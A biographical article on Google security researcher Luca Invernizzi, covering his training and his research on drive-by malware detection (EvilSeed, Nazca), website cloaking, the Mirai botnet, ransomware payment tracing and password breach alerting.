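# Luca Invernizzi: security research from UC Santa Barbara to Google

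## Training and career, from Pisa to Google in Switzerland

Luca Invernizzi is a computer security researcher at Google who studies how criminals spread malicious software and make money online, and builds systems to detect them. They trained as an engineer in Pisa, earned a doctorate at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB) in 2015 and joined Google that October. Their best-known work includes EvilSeed and Nazca, two systems from their doctoral years that search for malicious pages and downloads, and *Cloak of Visibility*, a study of websites that hide their real content from security tools. They also contributed to the main study of the Mirai botnet and to Magika, a tool that uses machine learning to identify what kind of data a file holds. C2D3's *Luca Invernizzi*, an undated biography on a University of Cambridge site, gives their post as Research Scientist Manager in Google's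 Security Research Group. In May 2026, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) still listed Invernizzi, a co-author, under Google.

### The attacks and the defences

Much of Invernizzi's early work concerns drive-by downloads, attacks in which merely visiting a web page installs malware, software made to harm or exploit a computer or its user, through a flaw in the browser. Help Net Security's *New detection system spots zero-day malware* divides such an attack into three phases. The attacker's code first exploits the flaw, then fetches and runs the malware, and finally the malware contacts the attacker's server for instructions. By then the computer belongs to a botnet, a group of infected machines that an attacker controls remotely. The page usually belongs to a harmless site where someone has planted code, as Invernizzi, Benvenuti and colleagues explained in *EVILSEED* (2012).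 Other pages don't need a browser flaw because they trick visitors into installing a fake video player or antivirus program.

Browsers and networks use blacklists to block known malicious addresses. The usual way to find these addresses is to run a crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically by following links, and pass the pages to a classifier, a program (often trained on labelled examples) that sorts them as harmless or malicious. In practice, a fast, rough filter selects pages for a slower, careful analysis that can take seconds per page. Invernizzi and colleagues cited a Google report on a system that processed a billion addresses a day and passed only about one in a thousand to the slower stage.

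At that volume, false positives (harmless items wrongly flagged as malicious) are more than a minor nuisance. A classifier that misjudged one harmless page in a thousand would raise about a million false alarms a day if it checked a billion pages daily.

### Robots first

Invernizzi came to security late. Their *Curriculum Vitae* starts with a bachelor's degree in computer engineering from the University of Pisa (2004 to 2007), followed by a master's in control engineering from the same university and a diploma from the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies, also in Pisa (both 2007 to 2010). On Sant'Anna's alumni site, Invernizzi mentions winning a full scholarship in a nationwide competition. Control engineering is about making machines regulate their own behaviour. On a personal home page, *Luca Invernizzi*, they call the master's a degree in robotics, which fairly describes what they did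 with it.

In 2008 Invernizzi was a visitor at UCSB, in mechanical engineering and not yet in computer science, working on an algorithm that let a group of ground vehicles share the patrol of an area. Real vehicles cooperated with simulated ones, and part of the code went into Player/Stage, an open-source robotics framework. The same year they built a six-legged robot with a student team that won a €40,000 grant and reached the final of a European Space Agency contest. From 2009 to 2010 Invernizzi was at the University of Hawaii, working on a mathematical model for steering autonomous underwater vehicles. One of the resulting papers, written with Monique Chyba and three others, dealt with how such a vehicle can handle a thruster failure.

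On the side, Invernizzi extended a task manager for the Linux desktop in 2010 through Google Summer of Code, which supports students working on open-source software. They stayed on as one of the task manager's core developers until 2012.

### The Santa Barbara lab

Invernizzi began the doctorate at UCSB in 2010, this time in computer science, and finished in 2015 with a 267-page dissertation, *Detecting the stealthy distribution of malicious and abusive content online*. The university library's record lists Christopher Kruegel and Giovanni Vigna as supervisors. Kruegel's *Curriculum Vitae* also includes Invernizzi among the PhD students who graduated that year.

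The two supervisors ran the Computer Security Group with Richard Kemmerer, who had started it decades earlier to study software reliability in general. Vigna came from Milan in 1997 with experience as a network engineer and hacker. Kruegel earned a doctorate in Vienna, was a postdoctoral researcher at UCSB and returned as a professor in 2007. Together they moved the group towards practical attacks. In UC Santa Barbara's *Computer Security Group Addresses Internet Vulnerabilities*, Vigna complained that other academics stop at proofs of concept, whereas "we go a step further and actually build programs that people can use". Kemmerer saw scientific value in giving the tools away, because other researchers could then check that they worked as advertised.

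Shortly before Invernizzi arrived, the lab's researchers also took control of Torpig, a botnet that stole bank and card details, and monitored it for ten days. This let them count 180,000 infected Windows computers, a figure that would have been hard to get any other way. They then worked with the FBI and the banks to notify the owners of the stolen accounts.

By December 2010, when the Santa Barbara Independent profiled it in *Just the Hackers You Need*, the group was also offering the public a service that checked suspicious web pages. Vigna and Kruegel had just formed a company, Lastline, to turn the research into products. The lab and the company were closely linked, and the EvilSeed paper lists Lastline as an affiliation for two of its six authors. Vigna writes in *Giovanni Vigna* that VMware bought Lastline in June 2020.

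Students learned by attacking systems in hacking contests. Vigna founded Shellphish, a hacking team that won the contest at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas in 2005, and Invernizzi competed with it from 2010 to 2015. The lab also ran its own student contest, the International Capture The Flag competition (iCTF), which Invernizzi helped design and organise for four years. In that period it grew from 73 teams in 2010 to 123 in 2013, according to *Ten Years of iCTF* (Vigna, Borgolte and colleagues, 2014), a paper Invernizzi wrote with seven others.

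In a contest of this kind, every team gets an identical server running programs with deliberate flaws. The players look for the flaws in their own copy, repair them without breaking the programs, and use what they learn to break into the other teams' servers. Each program holds a secret string, called the flag, and a team proves a break-in by submitting the stolen flag to the organisers before it expires. A program called the scorebot repeatedly connects to each server to check that its programs still work, because a team could otherwise block every attack by switching them off.

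The organisers changed the rules from year to year, according to Shellphish's *iCTF*. In 2011, players "laundered" money by running attacks that carried some risk, which gave the organisers data on how people weigh risk against reward. Invernizzi was second author of the resulting paper. In 2012 and 2013, teams gave their attack programs to the organisers, who scheduled them.

The scorebot disguised its connections as traffic from randomly chosen teams, because a team that recognised it could keep a program running only for the scorebot. Invernizzi later researched the same trick on criminal websites, where it is called cloaking and involves showing a harmless page to security companies' crawlers and a different one to human visitors.

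Invernizzi also held outside jobs during the doctorate. They tested web applications for security holes at AppFolio in 2011, and from 2012 to 2015 they led a project at The Activity Exchange, a service that handled health data from more than 200,000 users. The most important job for their research was a 2013 internship at Narus, a network-analysis company, where Invernizzi says they designed Nazca. Narus already had a connection with the lab, since Kruegel lists a $45,000 grant from the company in 2011.

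### Google and the anti-abuse team

Invernizzi started at Google in the United States as a research scientist on the anti-abuse research team, where their job was to understand and detect cloaked sites. Google uses "anti-abuse" to mean research on protecting users from fraud, malware, spam and account theft. Invernizzi became a senior research scientist in 2016 and worked on botnets, ransomware and internet measurement. They also took an executive MBA in 2018 and 2019. In 2020 they moved to Google Switzerland as a research scientist manager, and their *Curriculum Vitae*, which cites a 2025 ranking, still lists them in that post.

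Invernizzi has worked with Elie Bursztein more than with anyone else at Google. Bursztein was born in Paris, took a doctorate in computer science in France, was a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford and joined Google in 2011. He introduces himself as the leader of the anti-abuse research team on an older profile page, Google Research's *Elie Bursztein*, and a 2019 speaker biography, Black Hat's *Elie Bursztein*, describes him as leading "security & anti-abuse research". Bursztein writes in his own *Elie Bursztein* that he joined Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in 2023.

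Invernizzi's own list, *Publications*, shows how closely he has worked with Bursztein. It has 15 papers from 2016 to 2024, and Bursztein's name is visible on 12. Two of the other three have truncated author lists, and the third comes from Invernizzi's earlier work at Santa Barbara.

Invernizzi's move from the university to Google changed his employer and his data more than his circle of colleagues, because others from Santa Barbara also worked there. Ali Zand, who finished a doctorate under Kruegel in the same year as Invernizzi, joined the same research team, according to RSA Conference's *Ali Zand*. Yanick Fratantonio, who graduated from the lab in 2017, later became first author of the Magika paper.

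Invernizzi's *Curriculum Vitae* is the only source for much of this chronology, including the internship at Narus, the jobs at AppFolio and The Activity Exchange, the 2016 promotion, the 2020 move to a manager's post in Switzerland, and a $1.1 million grant for Android security research that they report having secured as a student. The PhD is well documented, since it appears in both the library's record and Kruegel's list, and signed papers place Invernizzi at UCSB and then at Google. The Narus internship has good circumstantial support, because four of the Nazca paper's eight authors worked there. The manager's title also appears in the Cambridge biography, but the wording is so close to Invernizzi's home page that it hardly counts as a second source. The date of joining Google, October 2015, comes from the Sant'Anna alumni page, again in Invernizzi's own words.

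### Reading the author lists

Nearly all of the research has several authors, often many, so it takes some care to tell how much of a given result is Invernizzi's. Computer security papers usually list the person who did most of the work first, the senior researcher last, and the rest in rough order of contribution, though people depart from this custom freely.

| Work | Year | Invernizzi's place | What the order suggests |
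|---|---|---|---|
| EvilSeed | 2012 | first of 6 | led the work |
| Nazca | 2014 | first of 8 | led the work |
| *Cloak of Visibility* | 2016 | first of 6 | led the work |
| Mirai study | 2017 | ninth of 19 | nothing, the order is alphabetical |
| Magika | 2024 | second of 12 | a large part, under another lead |
| Gemini 1.5 report | 2024 | one of hundreds | almost nothing |

EvilSeed follows the usual author order, with the student first and the two supervisors last. *Cloak of Visibility* does too, with Bursztein last. Nazca lists the supervisors fourth and sixth, according to the conference's page for Invernizzi, Miskovic and colleagues (2014), but Invernizzi's first place agrees with his account of having designed the system. The evidence is a little less consistent for Magika. The paper lists Invernizzi second, after Fratantonio, while the software's credits list Bursztein second and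 Invernizzi third.

The Mirai paper lists its authors alphabetically, from Antonakakis to Zhou, so Invernizzi's ninth place does not indicate how much they contributed. The report on Gemini 1.5, one of Google's language models, has 606 authors, according to Invernizzi's list of papers. These are the two most-cited papers on that list, with about 2,900 and 1,500 citations, compared with 271 for EvilSeed. Judging Invernizzi by citation counts would therefore give the most weight to the papers where Invernizzi's own contribution is hardest to identify.

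*ExploitGym*, a 2026 paper, presents a test of whether AI agents can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Its 16 authors come from universities, a research institute and three AI companies. Invernizzi is listed tenth, under Google, which places him among the industry partners. Wang and colleagues state in a footnote that the academic authors developed the benchmark's design and the experimental method, while the industry partners gave feedback on the design, arranged access to their models and helped run some of the experiments.

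## Doctoral research at UC Santa Barbara on how malware spreads

Invernizzi's 2015 dissertation, *Detecting the stealthy distribution of malicious and abusive content online*, describes online crime as the work of specialists. One criminal writes the code that attacks browsers, another knows cloaking, and together they run a malware delivery system that keeps working after defenders shut down parts of it. Blacklists and antivirus programs always lag behind. Invernizzi argues that the methods that let criminals work at scale and stay hidden also leave traces. When criminals generate thousands of pages from templates, the pages resemble one another. Moving malware around produces traffic that looks odd once someone combines the records of many victims, even if each victim's traffic looks innocent.

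EvilSeed (2012) uses similarities between pages, and Nazca (2014) uses unusual traffic. Other parts of the dissertation cover cloaking and weak points in popular websites.

### EvilSeed

Invernizzi and colleagues built EvilSeed to raise the "toxicity" of batches of web pages, their term for the share that was malicious. Wepawet, the lab's tool for careful page analysis, needed about a minute per page and could process roughly 100,000 pages a day, while a crawler on a single machine could collect millions. Nearly all of the crawled pages were harmless, so most of Wepawet's analysis found nothing.

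The system starts from a seed, a set of pages already known to be malicious. It includes both pages that criminals built themselves and legitimate pages that they compromised. A set of programs called gadgets then looks for other pages that resemble the seed or have some connection to it. Most gadgets do this by sending queries to search engines, which have already crawled much of the web, so a lab with two ordinary servers can borrow the work of a far larger operation. There were five gadgets:

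- The content gadget looks for telltale phrases. It takes every sequence of two to five words on the compromised pages, subtracts how often the sequence appears on pages from 16,000 popular sites, and searches for the ten phrases with the largest difference. It also searches for the main topics of each page.
- The links gadget asks search engines which pages link to a known malicious page, then collects all the other links on them. One of its finds was a neglected guestbook with 286 spam comments, 12 of them malicious.
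- The search-ranking gadget goes after criminals who build rings of pages to rank highly for popular searches. It visits a page as a user coming from Google, as a user who typed the address, and as Google's own crawler. If these visits end on different domains, the page is cloaking, and the gadget looks for related pages through its site, its links and its title.
- The registration gadget checks the domains that someone registered just before and just after a malicious one, because criminals tend to register domains in automated batches.
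- The DNS gadget uses an internet provider's records of which domains its customers looked up. If a customer reached a malicious domain, any site they had looked up in the previous four seconds may have sent them there.

None of this proves that a page is malicious, so every candidate goes to a checking step the team called the oracle. It combines Google's Safe Browsing blacklist, a classifier for pages that push fake antivirus software, and Wepawet, which runs a page's scripts in a specially equipped browser and looks for abnormal behaviour. Pages that the oracle confirms can join the seed and start new searches.

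For the main test, the team ran EvilSeed for 25 days alongside an ordinary crawler with a fast filter. Every malicious page the crawler found was added to EvilSeed's seed. The team used only the content, links and search-ranking gadgets, because they had no DNS records at the time and had not yet written the registration gadget. For comparison, they also ran search-engine queries unrelated to the seed, such as random words, trending topics and hand-written queries for vulnerable sites.

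| How the pages were found | Pages analysed | Malicious pages | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvilSeed | 226,140 | 3,036 | 1.34% |
| Unguided web searches | 63,936 | 219 | 0.34% |
| Crawler with filter | 437,251 | 604 | 0.14% |

EvilSeed's pages were almost ten times as likely to be malicious as the crawler's. At Wepawet's pace of 100,000 pages a day, EvilSeed would yield about 1,340 malicious pages and the crawler about 140. Part of the gain comes from using search engines, since unguided searches did more than twice as well as the crawler. The gadgets account for the remaining factor of four.

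Counting pages can exaggerate EvilSeed's advantage, because one bad site may hold hundreds of malicious pages. The advantage shrinks to about sixfold when counted by domain, with rates of 1.12% for EvilSeed and 0.18% for the crawler. EvilSeed still found malicious pages on 494 domains, compared with 98 for the crawler.

The gadgets varied in effectiveness. The content gadget's phrases and topics led to 1,923 of the malicious pages. One of its best phrases, "calendar about pregnancy", came from text that attackers had planted on more than 750 domains. Google and Bing blacklisted the affected pages gradually over ten months, which the team took as a sign that neither company was searching in this way.

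The search-ranking gadget found only 16 malicious pages, apparently because the seed contained no suitable campaign. In a later trial, the team started it with 248 cloaked pages, and the oracle classified 94% of the 12,063 pages the gadget submitted as malicious. But the gadget had visited 1.2 million pages to select those 12,063, and fewer than 1% of the pages it visited turned out to be malicious.

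The team tested the other two gadgets separately. In a year of registration records, a known malicious domain had another malicious domain registered directly before or after it 7.51% of the time, compared with 0.19% if registrations were unrelated. The DNS gadget started from 115 malicious domains and led to 171 malicious pages, but 90 of those domains led to none. The provider handed over its records only after 43 days of collection, and the team suspected that many infected pages had disappeared by then.

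EvilSeed's main limit is that it finds pages by their resemblance to known ones, so if the seed has no example of some kind of attack, the gadgets will not lead to one. Invernizzi and colleagues therefore presented it as an addition to crawling. In the test, EvilSeed found all 3,036 of its pages by starting from the 604 that the crawler had found. Attackers could also evade EvilSeed by keeping their pages out of search engines, but they would lose many of their victims.

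Invernizzi's *Publications* page lists the paper as a finalist for a 2012 best security paper award from AT&T and New York University.

### Nazca

Nazca, which Invernizzi began during the internship at Narus, finds malware by monitoring the traffic of a large network, such as an internet provider's, rather than by visiting web pages. It looks for the second phase of a drive-by download, when the computer fetches the malware itself. Earlier defences had focused little on this phase because, on the network, a computer fetching malware looks much like a user downloading a game.

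Invernizzi, Lee and colleagues explained in *Nazca* that the difference appears when many downloads are viewed together. They named the system after the giant drawings in the Peruvian desert, which make sense only when enough of each drawing is visible. Nazca extracts a short record of each relevant download, selects suspicious candidates, and then checks how they are connected.

#### Extracting the records

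Nazca skips images, video and other formats that rarely carry malware, so it has to identify what kind of data each file holds, whatever the file's name. Web servers declare a content type for each file they send, but the team found that these declarations were often misleading. Nazca instead inspects the start of each file with the library behind the Unix "file" command, for which Magika is a later replacement.

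For each remaining download, Nazca stores the IP addresses of both computers, the full URL, the label the requesting program uses to identify itself, and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the file's first kilobyte. These records take up about 286 kilobytes per customer per day. Nazca never examines what the downloaded program does.

#### Four warning signs

A download becomes a candidate if it shows at least one of four signs.

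One sign of malware distribution is a web address that keeps serving different files. Antivirus programs recognise known malware by its signature, a characteristic pattern in the file, so criminals repeatedly repackage their malware to change that pattern. The team used the training data to set the threshold at 12 versions a day. Addresses that serve antivirus updates also keep changing their files, so the team had to exempt the domains of well-known antivirus companies.

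Nazca also looks for distributed hosting, where several domains offer the same file. Criminals do this to keep their malware available when one domain is blacklisted. Legitimate companies also keep copies on many servers, so Nazca uses a classifier to tell the two apart. A legitimate company tends to have the same folders and file names on every server, under one main domain. Criminals more often use unrelated domains, sometimes all on one machine, and offer little except programs.

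Nazca also flags dedicated malicious domains. These offer a single program, found nowhere else in the traffic, and at most one other page. They often sit behind a chain of redirects that hides them from investigators. To reduce mistakes, the team counted only domains registered within the previous three years.

The remaining sign points to droppers, small programs that fetch more malware. A browser visits a site, and shortly afterwards a different program on the same computer downloads a file from that site. Nazca can detect the switch because the label identifying the program changes. It treats the download as suspicious if at least 90% of all requests with the new label fetched programs, because people don't use browsers that way.

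Trying to evade antivirus software makes a download easier for Nazca to detect. Repackaging the malware to avoid signatures produces the stream of changing files that Nazca looks for, and switching domains to avoid blacklists leaves the same file on many domains. A criminal could avoid both signs by putting one new file on one new domain, but that domain would then match the description of a dedicated malicious domain.

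#### Connecting the candidates

Each sign also catches harmless downloads, so Nazca draws a graph around every candidate. The graph links web addresses to the files they delivered, the servers they sit on and the customers who visited them. Other suspicious candidates nearby make it more likely that this one is malicious. The score of a candidate *j* is

*M*(*j*) = Σ 1/*d*(*i*, *j*),

where the sum runs over all other candidates *i* in the graph and *d* is the length of the shortest path between the two. A link from a web address to its file or server has length 1, a link to a customer has length 4, and every other link has length 2. Two web addresses that delivered the same file are therefore 2 apart, and each adds 1/2 to the other's score. Two that share only a visitor are 8 apart and add just 1/8, since people visit plenty of unrelated sites. A classifier then uses the scores to separate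 malicious candidates from harmless ones.

#### A week of real traffic

The team had nine days of traffic from a European internet provider. They used two days to develop the system and the other seven, from 22 to 28 October 2012, to test it. Help Net Security reported nine days of testing, but that figure includes the training data. The test traffic covered 58,335 internet addresses and about 3.6 million different files.

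In this test, Nazca caught 90.14% of the malicious downloads and cleared 98.14% of the harmless ones. Its alarms were correct 59.81% of the time. In the slides for the conference talk, also called *Nazca*, Invernizzi, Kruegel and colleagues reported that Nazca detected 292 web addresses with malware, compared with 4 for the blacklists.

About four in ten of Nazca's alarms were false, despite the "very low false positive rates" claimed in the paper's abstract. Nazca flagged only 1.86% of harmless downloads, but these far outnumber malicious ones. The 292 detections are about 90% of 324, which is also the number of suspicious candidates that the team confirmed as malware. If the 292 were among those 324, Nazca raised about 488 alarms in the week, of which about 196 were wrong. An analyst could probably review that many, but a provider could hardly block downloads automatically on this evidence.

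The provider had recorded only the start of each connection, so the team had to download the files again to check them. The provider had also held the data back for months for privacy reasons, and by then many files were gone. More than half of the candidates from the test week (637 of 1,219) remained unclassified. Some had probably disappeared because they were malicious, but the team did not count a file's disappearance as evidence of that.

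The team classified a file as malicious if at least two antivirus engines recognised it, an awkward standard for a system meant to find malware that antivirus software misses. Nazca also flagged malware on 19 domains that neither the blacklists nor the antivirus engines had caught, a smaller result but better evidence that it could find such malware. The team notified antivirus companies, which added the samples within a few weeks.

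The test also revealed 54 malware samples on four of the provider's own caching servers, which store copies of popular files to speed up downloads. In many cases, the provider was still delivering the malware to its customers after the criminals' original server had gone offline.

#### What Nazca could miss

The team concluded that Nazca needs a network of roughly 700 customers to work well, because about 7% of customers in the data had come into contact with malware distribution and the team could identify several distribution systems from the traffic of 50 infected customers. Nazca also misses isolated cases, such as a shopping program downloaded once by a user who had no contact with other malware.

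Encryption is a more serious problem, because Nazca reads unencrypted web traffic. When the team ran 3,000 malware samples in a test environment, encrypted web connections made up less than 1% of the total. The team argued that criminals had good reason to avoid encryption because browsers warn users about untrusted certificates and certificate authorities would not routinely approve malicious sites. That argument depends on certificates remaining hard for criminals to get.

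Criminals could also host malware on a legitimate service such as Dropbox or disguise it as an image, a format that Nazca normally skips. The team worried most that criminals would keep building completely separate distribution systems, with new domains, servers, files and victims each time. Nazca would then be too late, although this approach would cost the criminals money and limit their reach.

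The team patented the method as US patent 8,959,643, which Patent Leaderboard dates to 17 February 2015 and links to Narus. The inventors are the paper's authors, with Antonio Nucci in place of Marco Mellia. According to Patsnap's *Detecting malware infestations in large-scale networks* (2015), the patented method connects suspicious downloads through shared features such as a domain or file name, scores them and shows the score to an analyst. When the paper appeared, the team was still working on a version that internet providers could install themselves.

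### Misplaced trust in websites and apps

Invernizzi also worked on attacks that exploit trust in familiar sites and apps. Many websites load scripts from other companies' servers, and the browser gives these scripts the same powers as the site's own code. Nikiforakis, Invernizzi and colleagues (2012), in *You Are What You Include*, crawled more than three million pages and found that 88.45% of the 10,000 most popular sites loaded scripts this way. Some of those sites requested scripts from expired or mistyped domains, which anyone could register and use to supply malicious code. The team registered a few of these domains to measure the danger, but served no scripts from them. One, which Invernizzi's dissertation mentions, was a lapsed HBO domain that a page on hbo.com still used. Another, a misspelling of a Google advertising domain, received 163,188 unique visitors in 15 days.

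On Android phones, a malicious app could wait for the user to open a banking app and then cover it with an identical screen. In *What the App is That?* (2015), Bianchi, Corbetta, Invernizzi and colleagues added an indicator to the bar at the bottom of the screen that showed the app's verified developer and a secret picture chosen by the user. They tested it on 308 people with a fake Facebook app. Of those using ordinary Android, 8.08% recognised both attacks, compared with 59.14% of those who had the indicator but no explanation of it. In *Android UI Deception Revisited* (2016), Fernandes, Chen and colleagues considered this the right approach but found a weakness. The indicator checked the screen only once a second, and malware that timed its fake keyboard to appear between checks went undetected in 92% of attempts. They proposed a lock that keeps other apps' windows off the screen while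 the user is typing.

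## Research on online crime at Google, 2015 to 2020

Invernizzi had worked on cloaking well before joining Google. EvilSeed exposed cloaked pages by visiting them under three identities, and *Eyes of a human, eyes of a program*, a 2014 paper from Santa Barbara (listed under *Publications*), was about detecting attacks through differences between what people and programs see. Cloaking software checks whether a visitor calls itself Googlebot, the name of Google's own crawler, and whether it comes from Google's internet addresses. A university researcher can copy the name but can't send a crawler from those addresses, so Invernizzi could go further at Google.

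The resulting study, *Cloak of Visibility*, was Invernizzi's first paper with Bursztein. *Publications* shows both names on twelve papers, nine of them from 2016 to 2020. There may be more, because the page cuts some author lists short. Besides the five discussed below, the nine include a note on security training, two studies of the European "right to be forgotten" in search results, and a paper on Spotlight, a system for finding unknown families of malware. According to Google's research profile of Invernizzi, the team tested Spotlight on 67 million malware samples, and analysts used its results to identify three large botnets that committed advertising fraud.

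### Cloaking software and how to detect it

In *Cloak of Visibility* (2016), Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues studied how criminals' servers tell a crawler from a person, and what a crawler needs to get past them. They searched underground forums for cloaking software and obtained the ten most popular packages, priced from $167 to $13,188. They took the programs apart and found that most relied on the same few checks.

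The software first checked the visitor's internet address against blacklists. One blacklist, available for $350 a year and updated twice a day, contained 54,166 addresses, mostly of search-engine crawlers. Another covered more than 50 million addresses belonging to 122 organisations and individuals, including 30 security companies and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The software also checked whether the browser identified itself as a crawler, and some packages checked whether it could run JavaScript, the language of most web-page scripts. Other checks looked at behaviour, such as whether the visitor had come from a search engine or clicked through the pages in the expected order.

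Each of these checks can look like ordinary customisation, so the team's detector compared what different visitors received. It fetched every page with 11 browser profiles, three times each. The profiles ranged from a simple program using Googlebot's name and Google's network to a real Chrome browser on a mobile connection. For each pair of profiles, the detector measured differences in text, page structure, images, screenshots, topics and redirects.

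Legitimate pages also differ between visits, because news sites update their stories and many sites have a separate layout for phones. The detector therefore measured how much a page changed across the three visits from the same profile. If Googlebot got nearly the same page every time but a phone user got something quite different, cloaking was more likely. The detector also compared the pages' topics, since a phone layout usually covers the same subject as the desktop page. A classifier learned from labelled examples how much difference was suspicious.

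The team tested the classifier on 75,079 pages from popular sites, which they assumed were not cloaked, and 19,867 from counterfeit luxury shops that earlier researchers had identified as cloaked. It was right 95.5% of the time, with a false positive rate of 0.9%. This accuracy somewhat overstates its performance, because a program that labelled every page as not cloaked would have scored 79%. The classifier missed 18% of the pages labelled as cloaked, although the team found that some of these shops had gone offline or didn't cloak.

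The team then ran the detector on 135,577 unlabelled addresses from Google Search and Google Ads. It flagged 11.7% of the search results and 4.9% of the advertisements. These figures apply only to the risky subjects the team had chosen, such as luxury brands and weight-loss products. If the detector's error rates were the same as in the test, the true figure would be closer to 13% for search and still about 4.9% for advertisements.

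Invernizzi and colleagues expected criminals to keep adding checks, which would force defenders to keep adding profiles. They proposed checking pages in real visitors' browsers instead. A search engine could give each link a short summary of the page its crawler saw, and the user's browser could compare that summary with the page it received. Frequently updated pages would still cause false warnings. If browsers reported mismatches to the search engine, the system would also have to protect private pages and withstand fake reports.

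### The Mirai botnet

Google could study cloaking largely with its own data, but Mirai, a botnet made up mainly of small internet-connected devices, was too widespread for one organisation to observe fully. In late 2016 its operators used it for distributed denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a website with traffic from many machines. In *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, Bursztein lists the study's partners as Google, Akamai, Cloudflare, Merit Network, Georgia Tech and the universities of Illinois and Michigan.

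The partners pooled data including traffic to unused internet addresses, internet scans, captured copies of the malware and attack records. Infected devices searched for new victims by contacting addresses at random, so traffic to unused addresses revealed which devices Mirai had taken over. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) used seven months of data to trace Mirai's growth to a peak of 600,000 infections.

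Mirai spread by trying common factory-set usernames and passwords, which many device owners had never changed. In a retrospective analysis of the 2016 attacks, Antonakakis and colleagues concluded that even beginners' techniques could capture enough cheap devices to threaten some of the best-defended sites on the internet.

### Following ransom payments

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them, usually in Bitcoin. Bitcoin helps criminals because its addresses carry no names, but every transaction is public. In *Tracking Ransomware End-to-end* (2018), Huang, Aliapoulios and colleagues used that public record to estimate how much ransomware gangs earned and where they exchanged the money.

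The team first needed addresses that definitely belonged to the gangs. It got 25 from victims' reports. It collected 60 more from ransom notes by running Cerber and Locky, two large ransomware families that gave each victim a separate address, on its own machines.

To find the rest, the team looked for addresses that had paid into the same transaction. A single Bitcoin transaction can draw money from several addresses, and whoever creates it normally needs the secret keys to all of them, so those addresses probably have the same owner. By following these links repeatedly, the team could expand one known address into a cluster.

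This works only after the gang has moved money out of the known address, and nobody had paid the ransoms on the team's own machines. So the researchers sent 0.001 bitcoin to each of the 60 addresses. Locky's operators combined these payments with other income, which revealed a cluster of 7,093 addresses. Cerber's operators first passed each payment through another address, but the researchers could still trace the money to a cluster of 8,526. Any one of the payments to a gang would have been enough to reveal its cluster.

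The team counted only payments that fitted a known pattern, because some of the money entering a cluster was not ransom. Locky ransoms, for example, were multiples of half a bitcoin. This left $16,322,006 from 19,750 likely victims of five ransomware families over 22 months. Cerber accounted for about $7.7 million and Locky for $6.6 million.

The total is probably well below what ransomware earned in those years. The team tracked ten families but left out five because it could identify less than half of their income as likely ransom. Even the families it included could have kept money in clusters that no known address led to. The total may also include some payments that didn't come from real victims, since the researchers couldn't confirm every matching payment, but this uncertainty is smaller.

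Later studies covered much larger sums. *A Tale of Two Markets* (2023) analysed 13,497 payments worth more than $101 million, and Cable, Gray and McCoy, in *Showing the Receipts*, published a dataset of payments totalling over $900 million. Damon McCoy had also worked on the 2018 study.

Tracing the money that left the clusters proved useful to law enforcement. Locky's operators sent about $3.2 million, or 41% of the money leaving their cluster, to BTC-e, a Russian-run exchange that US authorities later seized. The exchange's internal records could have linked those payments to bank accounts.

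Huang and colleagues also chose, for ethical reasons, not to visit Cerber victims' payment pages to see how many people paid. They had intercepted enough of Cerber's traffic to identify individual victims' pages. But the first visit to a page started a five-day countdown, after which the ransom doubled, so the researchers might have raised the ransom for a victim who hadn't yet seen the page.

Invernizzi was fourth of the ten authors and first of the three from Google. The three also presented the work at the Black Hat security conference. *Tracking ransomware payments end to end* (Invernizzi, McRoberts and Bursztein, 2017) showed how to follow payments to the points where criminals cashed out.

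### Checking passwords without revealing them

Criminals who steal usernames and passwords from one website often try them on others. This is called credential stuffing, and it works because people reuse passwords. By 2019, billions of stolen logins were circulating publicly, so attackers could often see which accounts were at risk when the owners could not.

Some existing warning services checked only the username, so they could warn a user who had already changed the password. Others checked only the password, so they could warn a user because a stranger had used the same one. Checking the exact pair avoids both problems, but the obvious method is to send the username and password to the service, which then becomes a security risk itself.

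In *Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting*, Thomas, Pullman and colleagues (2019) designed a way to check a user's login against a service's collection of stolen ones when neither side trusts the other. The service should not learn the user's login, and the user should not be able to copy the collection. Invernizzi was sixth of the 11 authors.

The method uses a hash, or fingerprint, of the username and password together, which the team made deliberately slow to compute. It also uses "blinding", which disguises a hash with a secret number. Mathematically, the hash becomes a point *H* on an elliptic curve, and blinding it with the secret number *a* gives *H*ᵃ. Someone who knows *a* can undo the blinding, while anyone else sees what looks like a random value. The check has four steps:

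1. The service prepares its database in advance. It hashes every stolen username and password, blinds each hash with its own secret number *b*, and stores the result, *H*ᵇ. It sorts the entries into 65,536 groups according to the first two bytes of the original hash.
2. When a user logs in somewhere, the user's browser computes the same kind of hash and blinds it with a new random number *a*. It sends the service *H*ᵃ and the first two bytes of the unblinded hash.
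3. The service blinds *H*ᵃ again with *b*, which gives *H*ᵃᵇ. It returns this value along with every entry in the matching group.
4. The browser removes its own blinding from *H*ᵃᵇ, which leaves *H*ᵇ, and looks for that value in the group. If it is there, the login has leaked.

The protocol works because the order of blinding doesn't matter. The browser ends up with its own login blinded by the service's secret number, without the protocol revealing the number to the browser or the login to the service. The browser makes the comparison, so the protocol doesn't reveal the result to the service either.

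The two bytes in step 2 reveal some information, but Thomas and colleagues estimated that at least 357,000 other username and password pairs worldwide would share them. The user receives thousands of stolen logins but can't read them without *b*. Testing another guess requires computing another slow hash and sending another request, so the service is a poor tool for guessing passwords.

Because the two bytes depended partly on the password, a dishonest service that already knew someone's username could still use them to rule out most password guesses. The team described a version that took the two bytes from a hash of the username alone, and planned to switch to it. That version reveals nothing about the password, but it doubles the hashing work and hides each user among fewer usernames, about 60,000.

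#### The trial

The team loaded the service with more than 4 billion stolen logins and released a Chrome extension, Password Checkup, to query it. Between 5 February and 4 March 2019, 667,716 people installed the extension, and it checked 21,177,237 logins. Of these, 316,531 (1.5%) used a leaked username and password.

The rate was 0.2% on government sites and 0.3% on financial sites, but 6.3% on entertainment sites, where people may share accounts or care less about losing them.

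Users changed their password after 26% of the warnings, and 94% of the new passwords were at least as strong as the old ones. They told the extension to ignore another 26%. The extension couldn't change passwords itself, and the team suspected that some people gave up because they didn't know how to change a password on a particular site.

The 1.5% figure is a lower bound because the extension counted a leaked login only the first time it appeared, but counted safe logins every time. People who install a security extension may also be more careful than most. In an earlier study of Google accounts, Thomas, Invernizzi and others had found that 6.9% of leaked logins still worked. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show how many people would have changed their passwords without a warning.

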